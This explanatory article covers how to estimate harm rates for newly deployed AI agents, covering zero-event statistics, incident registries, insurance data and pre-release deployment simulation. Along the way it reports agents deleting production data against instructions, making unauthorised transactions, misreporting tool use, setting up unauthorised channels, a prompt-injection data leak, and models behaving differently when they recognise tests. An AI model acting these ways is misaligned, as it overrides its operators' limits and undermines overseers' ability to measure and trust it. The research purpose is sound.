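# Estimating harm rates for new AI agent deployments when incident data is sparse

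## What is being estimated, and why a short record says little

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records in a database. This definition follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models. The study notes that the field has no agreed definition. In its data, from late 2025 and early 2026, software engineering made up nearly half of agent activity, while customer service, sales and finance had small shares. Anyone who deploys an agent must decide how much it may do before a person checks it. That decision depends largely on how often the agent causes harm, but people usually make it early, when the agent has run for a few weeks and little or nothing has gone wrong.

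The quantity to estimate is the harm rate, the expected number of harmful incidents of a stated kind per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, which an organisation can count in tasks, actions or hours of operation. If each task takes five actions, one incident per 1,000 tasks equals 0.2 per 1,000 actions, so a rate can't be compared with others unless its unit is stated. For an agent that does office work, 1,000 tasks is a convenient unit, since most organisations already count tasks.

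### How much the agent may do alone

An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do without a person's approval or involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plans and decides; the agent's suggestions wait for approval |
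| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or refuses; may set in advance which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Reads the activity logs; can switch the agent off |

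The role names describe the person, but some other scales use the same words for the machine. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale in which "consultant" is a low level where the AI acts only when a human calls on it. Two organisations that both report a "consultant" agent may therefore mean quite different things.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still be required to ask permission before every step. An organisation can therefore change an agent's level of autonomy overnight without changing the model or tools, and the harm rate may change with it. A harm rate applies to an agent at a particular level of autonomy, and using it for another level requires justification.

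They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency even if it runs all day without supervision. For the worst kinds of harm, the agent's tools may matter more than its level of autonomy. Whether or not anyone is supervising it, an agent is a much smaller threat to a database if it doesn't have permission to delete it.

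People tend to give an agent more autonomy as they gain experience with it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic found that newer users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. The company interprets this as trust building steadily. Whether a given amount of experience justifies that trust is a statistical question, and answering it requires a clear definition of what to count.

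### Failures, near misses and incidents

An incident is an event in which an agent's action harmed someone. Many failures harm nobody. For example, a billing agent that gives up halfway and leaves the account unchanged has failed at its task, but it hasn't caused an incident. A near miss is a harmful action that the agent attempted but that a person, a safeguard or luck stopped.

Published definitions disagree about whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD's definition of an AI incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident require harm to have happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. The paper lists the boundary between an incident and a near miss among the field's open problems.

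Counting incidents can mix harm that occurred with harm that was only shown to be possible, as two events from the summer of 2025 illustrate. In June, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. In July, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, records the Replit deletion as realised harm and the Copilot attack as a demonstrated capability, because no source documented harm to a customer from the attack.

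Near misses are still worth counting separately, because they show what the agent tried to do and often outnumber incidents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations routinely collect near misses alongside accidents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, so for now an organisation that wants near-miss data about agents will mostly have to log its own.

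### An invented deployment

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company uses an agent to correct charges, issue refunds and update payment details in customer billing accounts. A person must approve each action before it takes effect. In the terms of Feng and colleagues, that person is an approver, with the strictest possible condition for approval. In its first month the agent does 4,000 tasks with no incidents. The approvers reject six harmful actions, which are near misses.

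The company also has figures from ten comparable deployments, all run with approval. Each did 4,000 tasks, and their incident counts were 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 and 7.

An ordinary incident, such as a customer charged twice, costs the company $200. Permanently losing the billing database would cost $5 million. The Replit deletion is a real event of roughly this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes another, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

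These two harms need separate rates, because a pooled rate would reflect almost nothing but double charges. One lost database costs as much as 25,000 ordinary incidents. If ordinary incidents happened at 0.5 per 1,000 tasks, that many would take 50 million tasks, or about a thousand years of this deployment. Losing a database once in a thousand years would therefore double the average cost of the agent's mistakes, and no monthly incident count would show it. The month's record is direct evidence about the rate of ordinary incidents, but database losses need other methods because their tolerable rate is far too low to measure with 4,000 tasks.

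### From a count to a rate

Suppose every task carries the same small chance λ of an incident, whatever happened on the other tasks. Over n tasks the expected number of incidents is λn, and the actual number varies around it by luck. The chance of exactly k incidents is then very nearly

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. With k = 0 it reduces to e^(−λn), the chance of a clean record. The exact chance that n tasks all go well is (1 − λ)^n, which is close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. For the billing agent's 4,000 tasks, the Poisson formula gives the following.

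| True harm rate per 1,000 tasks | Expected incidents in 4,000 tasks | Chance of a clean month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5% |
| 1.75 | 7 | 0.1% |

A month without incidents hardly distinguishes between the low rates at the top of this table, such as 0.1 and 0.25. It does make high rates at the bottom very hard to believe, such as the 1.75 recorded by the worst of the ten comparable deployments.

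The rule of three turns this into a 95% upper bound on the harm rate. The bound is the rate λ at which n tasks would produce no incidents only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. For the billing agent, that is 3/4,000, or 0.75 per 1,000 tasks.

The rule has a long history in medicine. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) credit it to papers from 1981 and 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained it to fellow surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in their series of endoscopic operations. They stated it for series of more than 30 patients because the approximation is loose for smaller ones.

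The exact formula is better for very short records. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) examines a common rule of thumb that lets an agent perform a type of action unattended once a person has approved it ten times without a rejection. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives p = 25.9%, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after ten clean tasks. As Taneja and Weber point out, ten tasks are too few to tell an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. The bound is different from the chance that the eleventh task fails, which is 1 in 12, or about 8.3%, if every failure rate is assumed equally likely at the start.

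The same arithmetic also shows how long a clean record must be to meet a given tolerance for failure. Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator who will accept a 5% failure rate needs 59 clean approvals in a row, and one who will accept 0.5% needs 598. The billing company would need 30,000 tasks without an incident to show that ordinary incidents happen less than 0.1 times per 1,000 tasks, which would take seven and a half months at the present pace.

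The model assumes that tasks are independent, which can make an agent's record look like stronger evidence of safety than it is. One misunderstanding can spoil a whole batch of accounts, and Taneja and Weber warn that such correlation can only increase the amount of evidence needed. It also makes incidents harder to count. If the agent applies one wrong discount to 300 customers, the log may show one incident or 300, and Sidhu and colleagues also list how to count such cases as an unsolved problem. Counting one incident with a large cost is closer to what the Poisson model assumes.

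Even if no incidents were recorded, some may have happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports zero adverse effects, reviewers ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Follow-up time matters for agents too, because a customer charged twice on the 28th may not complain until the next statement.

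### Two naive answers and a bound

The company now has two obvious estimates of its agent's harm rate. Its own record shows 0 incidents in 4,000 tasks, a rate of zero. The comparable deployments had 20 incidents in 40,000 tasks, or 0.5 per 1,000. At that rate, the company would average two incidents a month, costing $400 in total.

Zero can't be the right estimate of this agent's harm rate. An agent with exactly the population's average rate would still have a month without incidents about one time in seven. The rule-of-three upper bound of 0.75 is above the population average of 0.5, so the month without incidents does not show that this agent is better than average.

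The figure of 0.5 has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the 4,000 tasks the company has observed. Using it also means treating the ten deployments as interchangeable, although four had no incidents and one had seven, and the new agent may resemble either kind.

The figure of 0.75 is cautious, but it is an upper bound, which can be far from an estimate of the risk. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, with no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. Those data alone give an upper bound of 1.8%. The older agent was known to cause such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and nobody had reason to think the new one was twelve times worse. When Winkler and colleagues included that knowledge in the calculation, the estimated risk was 0.022%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. The exact figures depend on how strongly one believes the two agents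 are alike, but the upper limit stayed well below 1.8% for any reasonable strength of belief they tried.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object to the bound for a related reason. If a new procedure is judged by its worst case, it needs an excessive amount of data before it can look better than an established one. They propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate after n clean trials, which for the billing agent is 0.1 per 1,000. The same clean month therefore yields 0, 0.1 or 0.75 per 1,000, depending on the formula. There are too few data to choose between these figures, so narrowing the range requires information from outside the record.

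All of these figures describe an agent with a person checking each action. The reviewers stopped six harmful actions in 4,000 tasks, or 1.5 per 1,000, which is twice the rule-of-three upper bound on the incident rate. Taneja and Weber point out that if the reviewer was catching the bad cases, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer. The company wants to know the harm rate without the reviewer, which its incident count does not measure.

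The company first needs a starting estimate from public incident records, pre-launch tests and deployments like its own. It then combines that estimate with its own month of data, weighting each by how much it can be trusted. Next it has to check whether the month was a fair sample of what the agent will do later, and with less supervision. It also needs a separate estimate of the chance of losing the database, built from the steps that would have to go wrong. The company needs both estimates before it can decide which billing changes, if any, the agent may make on its own.

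## Looking for a base rate in public incident records

The average of 0.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks in the billing example comes from ten deployments with counts of both incidents and tasks. Few organisations have such figures when they launch an agent, so many will turn to public incident records. They need a population prior, which is a probability distribution for the new deployment's harm rate based on comparable deployments, before its own record is considered. Building one requires an average rate and some idea of how much rates differ between deployments. Public records currently provide neither, but they do show which kinds of failure happen.

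### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

The Agent Incident Registry, published in September 2026, is a natural place to start because it covers agents specifically. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source they could retrieve and a supporting quotation.

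In some of these records, the AI was only the target of an attack, or a person acted on its output. In 336 records, a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm, meaning a real person or organisation suffered a consequence.

This percentage is a share of published records, so it depends on what people choose to publish. The full catalogue shows how strongly.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
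|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 38% involve realised harm. If security researchers had published twice as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations, with the same results, that share would have fallen to about a quarter, although nothing would have changed for anyone running an agent.

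A few publishers also strongly affect the share of records with realised harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Excluding it raises the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The usual 95% interval for 81 out of 336 is 20% to 29%, so it greatly understates the uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues warn that no count in the registry is an estimate of how often agents fail.

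The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. Its 92 failures without an attacker include destructive commands and posts that nobody asked the agent to publish. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every InjecAgent case involved instructions planted by an attacker. A billing agent could therefore pass the whole suite and still charge customers twice when no attacker is involved.

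### Why the registry seems to show that autonomy causes harm

Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm rises with the autonomy the agent exercised, from 8% for both assistants and agents that needed approval to 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Anyone setting an autonomy level might take these shares as a measure of the danger. The next table separates out the field events, meaning attacks seen in real use and failures without an attacker.

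| Autonomy in the event | Records | With realised harm | Field events | Field events with realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 |
| Approval needed | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 of 33 |

The share of records with realised harm closely follows the share that are field events. Most field events involved harm, whatever the level of autonomy, but almost no disclosures or demonstrations did. The assistants look safe mainly because 76 of their 83 records are researchers' findings.

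Kumar and colleagues also reweighted the full catalogue so that every autonomy group had the same mix of disclosure routes. The shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and the steady rise disappeared. This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless, since the figure for agents that needed approval depends on one or two records in the categories that matter most. More autonomy may well raise the harm rate, but the registry can't show whether it does, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed at each level, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked.

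The closest match for the billing company is the group of 25 records in which the agent needed approval, two of which involved realised harm. Those two incidents would be a rate of 0.002 per 1,000 tasks if they occurred in a million tasks, and a thousandth of that if they occurred in a billion.

### The missing denominator

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report harm and how widely they use AI, as well as on the harm rate, which is how often AI use causes harm.

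Even the counts depend heavily on method. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm). Both rely mostly on news. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them. The OECD's monitor uses language models to classify clusters of articles from a four-day window, so a later article about an old event can appear as a new incident.

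Their remedy is to estimate harm and exposure separately. The analyst first defines who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which events count as harm, and over what period. For each quantity, the analyst then uses direct measurements if they exist, proxies if they don't, and expert judgement if neither is available. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The harm recorded in databases serves only as a lower bound on the total.

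That bound can be extremely loose. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024. The AI Incident Database had two matching cases for that year. The estimate relies on strong assumptions, such as that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the database would have missed nearly all of these conversations.

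An incident has to pass six filters to reach a database. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure, record it and disclose it. The database's editors must then find the report and judge it to be in scope. If half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database. The share would probably be much lower for double charges, because a clerk refunds the customer and no journalist hears of it.

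A usable rate requires incident reports and a measure of exposure, and self-driving cars have both. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles even though the count nearly doubled. Although miles are a natural unit of exposure and companies are legally required to report crashes, the mileage still had to come from industry totals and company milestones.

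The framework works better for estimating trends than levels. If a database consistently captures 1% of incidents, its count will still double when the number of incidents doubles. But a population prior depends on the level, which the same database would understate by a factor of 100.

### What a report would have to record

More incident reports would not provide a base rate unless they also recorded cases where nothing went wrong. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations of agents. Only one of the 22 incidents came from an ordinary deployment, and the others happened in evaluations, internal tests or training.

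Bouke treats an agent's run as a series of attempts. Each attempt ends the run with approved completion, a safe stop or an effect outside the permitted scope, or else the agent carries on until it runs out of attempts. The chance e of an out-of-scope effect on a given attempt is

e = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that its surroundings let the action through. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, the agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Someone who saw only the three successes would learn little about how the agent tends to behave.

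The billing company can separate a and b in the same way, using tasks in place of attempts. For its agent, a is the near-miss rate of 1.5 per 1,000, and the observed b is zero. The public would not see these figures, because people write incident reports after an action has got past the safeguards. The reports in Bouke's audit don't give the number of out-of-scope attempts that came before the successful one or the number that safeguards blocked.

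Bouke proposes that an incident report should state:

- whether the agent could have completed the task within its permitted scope;
- whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, and whether it used it;
- which weakness let the action through, such as an exposed password or open internet access;
- how many agents took part and whether they shared a channel;
- when the event happened, when someone detected it and when the organisation disclosed it.

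These facts help explain an incident, but calculating a rate also requires a log of every attempt, including blocked ones and those in runs that ended well. The log must include a definition of an attempt and the number of attempts the agent was allowed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect and a 1% chance of finishing properly, the chance of an out-of-scope effect rises from 1% with one attempt to about 9% with up to ten, so a rate per run means little without the limit. None of the 102 evaluations published everything needed for Bouke's full calculation, and they used 17 different units for an attempt.

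Public databases are unlikely to obtain such logs soon. Ezell and colleagues note that reporting is voluntary, so the databases usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning, and recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs for investigators. An organisation could also use these logs to calculate its own harm rate and share it with others.

### What insurers and regulators hold

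Insurers should be a better source because they know how many customers they cover as well as how many claim. The cyber insurer Coalition has claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders. However, its *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses the data to study how AI is changing cyber risk rather than how often a policyholder's own agent makes a costly mistake.

AI losses are hard to find in insurance claims. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, yet it isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Allianz says this is because many AI losses are classified under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and most insurers aren't yet equipped to track them. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a RAND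 report by Romanosky and Robinson that drew on insurers' filings, incident databases and federal lawsuits. The report found that most insurers have not said whether their policies cover AI losses.

The early loss history mostly covers other harms. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI rarely appear. Deployers may still have many losses that such records miss. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared the AI Incident Database with US federal court opinions and found that AI safety failures and limitations, a category that makes up 26% of the database's incidents, had no clear counterpart in the opinions. A $200 double charge is also too small to be worth a claim or a lawsuit.

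In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call on insurers to build a shared incident database that combines public reports with policyholders' private data. They also doubt that claims histories will stay useful for long, because the technology changes faster than losses accumulate.

Mandatory reporting has not filled the gap either. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the law as it stood in May 2026:

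| Law | Who must report | What they must report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | No duty on authorities to combine or publish the reports |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | No public disclosure requirement |
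| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | No public disclosure requirement |

They found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. The billing company's double charges would hardly qualify under any of these laws. Broader reporting requirements would help, but they would supply only the numerator of a harm rate. Kumar and colleagues note that even NASA's long-running voluntary aviation reporting system carries a warning that its reports cannot show how often events occur.

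### Choosing the comparison group

A usable outside rate is therefore more likely to come from a supplier, a sister company or an industry group than from a public database. The organisation then has to decide which deployments count as comparable, such as those with the same model, tools, task or industry.

Deployments with the same model are easy to find, since Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models underlie more than 80% of deployments. But Ezell and colleagues list causes of incidents other than the model, including the standing instructions, the surrounding software, the tools and the quality of the information the agent receives. A model can also change while keeping its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it noticeably more flattering, an effect the company struggled to explain.

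The task can matter a great deal even when the model stays the same. Bouke analysed an OpenAI evaluation in which agents set up an unauthorised message board. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these were about 47 times as likely as the others to be discussed on the board. A deployment with many impossible requests may therefore be a poor guide to one with few.

Tools limit which harms are possible, but public records can't be used to match deployments by tool access, because the Agent Incident Registry has no usable information on it for any of its 487 records. Industry is the weakest criterion for matching, since a bank's billing agent has more in common with a retailer's billing agent than with the bank's own research assistant. For ordinary billing errors, it makes sense to match on task, tools and autonomy level first, then on model, and on industry only if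 enough deployments remain.

Each extra criterion makes the deployments in the group more alike but leaves fewer of them. Suppose the true average is 0.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks and only three of the ten billing deployments meet a stricter standard. Those three did 12,000 tasks, so the expected number of incidents is six, but chance could easily produce anywhere from 2 to 11, or 0.17 to 0.92 per 1,000. For all ten deployments, the same calculation gives 12 to 29 incidents, or 0.30 to 0.73 per 1,000.

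A small group also makes it easier to pick a convenient answer. The three best of the ten deployments had no incidents, and the three worst had 15, a rate of 1.25 per 1,000. The company should therefore write down its criteria for choosing comparable deployments before it looks at the counts.

### A checklist for accepting an outside rate

Whether an outside rate can inform the prior depends on the answers to five questions. The same questions apply to a rate that a developer has forecast by replaying old traffic.

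| Item | What to find out | The ten billing deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Which harms count, and does the figure include near misses or demonstrations? | 20 incidents; near misses excluded |
| Denominator | How many tasks, actions or hours does the figure cover, including deployments with no incidents? | 40,000 tasks, including four deployments with no incidents |
| Detection method | Who looked for harm, how, and for how long afterwards? | The company must ask |
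| Autonomy level | What could the agent do without approval? | All ten ran with approval |
| Date | When did the tasks run, and on which version of the model? | The company must ask |

A rate can be wrong even when someone supplies a denominator. If only the six deployments with incidents had shared their figures, the average would have been 20 in 24,000, or 0.83 per 1,000 instead of 0.5. The date of a rate also matters because agents change quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a rate from a year ago may describe agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long.

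If the denominator is missing, the company should reject the figure, because it isn't a rate. For other gaps in the data, it should use a wider prior. For example, if the operators of the ten deployments might have found only half of their incidents, the company should allow for an average between 0.5 and 1 per 1,000.

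## Measuring a starting rate before launch

An organisation that can't find an acceptable outside rate can try to measure its own starting rate. Developers already test models heavily before release, but the failure rates in those tests are poor forecasts of the rates after launch. OpenAI has developed an alternative called deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to a sample of real past conversations.

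### Why test failure rates mislead

Test designers usually pick tasks because they are hard. For example, one of OpenAI's test sets consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares results on these prompts with what happened in ordinary ChatGPT use. Some of its figures for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, are below.

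| Disallowed content | Failures per 100,000 difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 real responses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 39.0 | 146 |
| Graphic violence | 16,900 | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0 | 11.4 | none |

No single factor converts the test rates into the real ones. Williams and colleagues also fitted a separate conversion for each category, using three earlier models. The conversion for non-violent crime predicted 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 16 times as high.

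Tests of agents have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes tests in simulated office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Even when told when to ask for confirmation, the model made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%. A billing company that took this as its starting rate would expect 43 unauthorised transactions per 1,000 tasks, although few customers write requests designed to make an agent fail.

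Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of the test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. The tests were often recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the task, so they also searched the model's written reasoning. In 27% of samples from tests for scheming, where a model might covertly pursue its own goals, the model reasoned that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low. Difficult prompts push the rate up, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

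### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation avoids both problems by using ordinary conversations. It has five steps:

1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
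4. The developer fixes a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, in this case a written prompt for another model. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

The final comparison tests the simulation but not the graders. If a grader misses half of all lies, it will do so both before and after release, so the forecast will still look accurate.

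Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with file attachments, so the main results concern ordinary chat. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

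The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so the team made its final forecasts without knowing the outcomes, though it made some of them after release.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three releases, the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

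A stronger baseline is to assume that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This split favors the simulation, because the old rate was bound to be wrong in the categories that changed. Nobody knows before launch which categories those will be.

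If the organisation has a rate for the previous model, that rate is therefore a reasonable forecast and takes no extra work. The simulation is more useful for warning of large changes, although a large predicted change may be a simulation error.

OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, 19 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of four of the real rate.

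The remaining forecast, for "calculator hacking", was wrong by a factor of 21. In this behavior, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate of 11.0, used as the forecast, would have been wrong by a factor of only three.

### Where the errors come from

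A forecast can fail because people send the new model different requests, or because the simulated conditions differ from the live service. To isolate the effect of the simulated conditions, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. This kept the model and the requests the same as in real use, so any gap between the simulated and real results came from the simulated conditions. To isolate the effect of the requests, they compared GPT-5.4's responses to its own users' conversations with its responses to conversations from GPT-5.2.

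The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate responses and the software behind ChatGPT, and has since fixed this difference.

An organisation can run the first of these checks before launch by replaying its current model and comparing the result with that model's known rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that this check gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as concealing uncertainty. OpenAI also compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. An organisation could forecast the new model's rate by multiplying the old model's real rate by the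 ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one.

According to the same report, OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed its simulation so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with real use. An organisation that wants to know how far to trust its forecasts has to keep the old measuring procedure running until the results are in.

Even a perfect simulation would be estimating a rate that changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation. The researchers now think the most recent conversations may be the best ones to sample.

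### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change things. If the billing company replayed last month's requests with live payment tools, the agent would issue real refunds, but without any tools it couldn't do the work.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI's own employees. They gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about what guessing would produce.

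OpenAI has since used the method to forecast how agents will behave inside the company. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that the model would take more seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, than GPT-5.5 did. When OpenAI monitored employees' real use, it found an increase similar in size to the forecast.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.63 per 1,000 tasks) and Sol received 73 (1.35 per 1,000). If the flags are independent, Astra's rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7 times Sol's, so the improvement in the simulation is probably not due to chance.

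This result is less certain to carry over to real use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this exclusion only removes suspicions the models wrote down, and OpenAI also found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol could. On the other hand, reasoning about grading and monitoring was about equally common in real and simulated traffic. OpenAI treats these results as a signal about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for customers.

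### Finding realistic tasks without a developer's data

Most organisations don't have millions of past conversations with a model. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

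Public data are much less reliable for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) looked separately at six categories connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the paper's sample had at most two user messages, so they don't resemble an agent's long series of actions.

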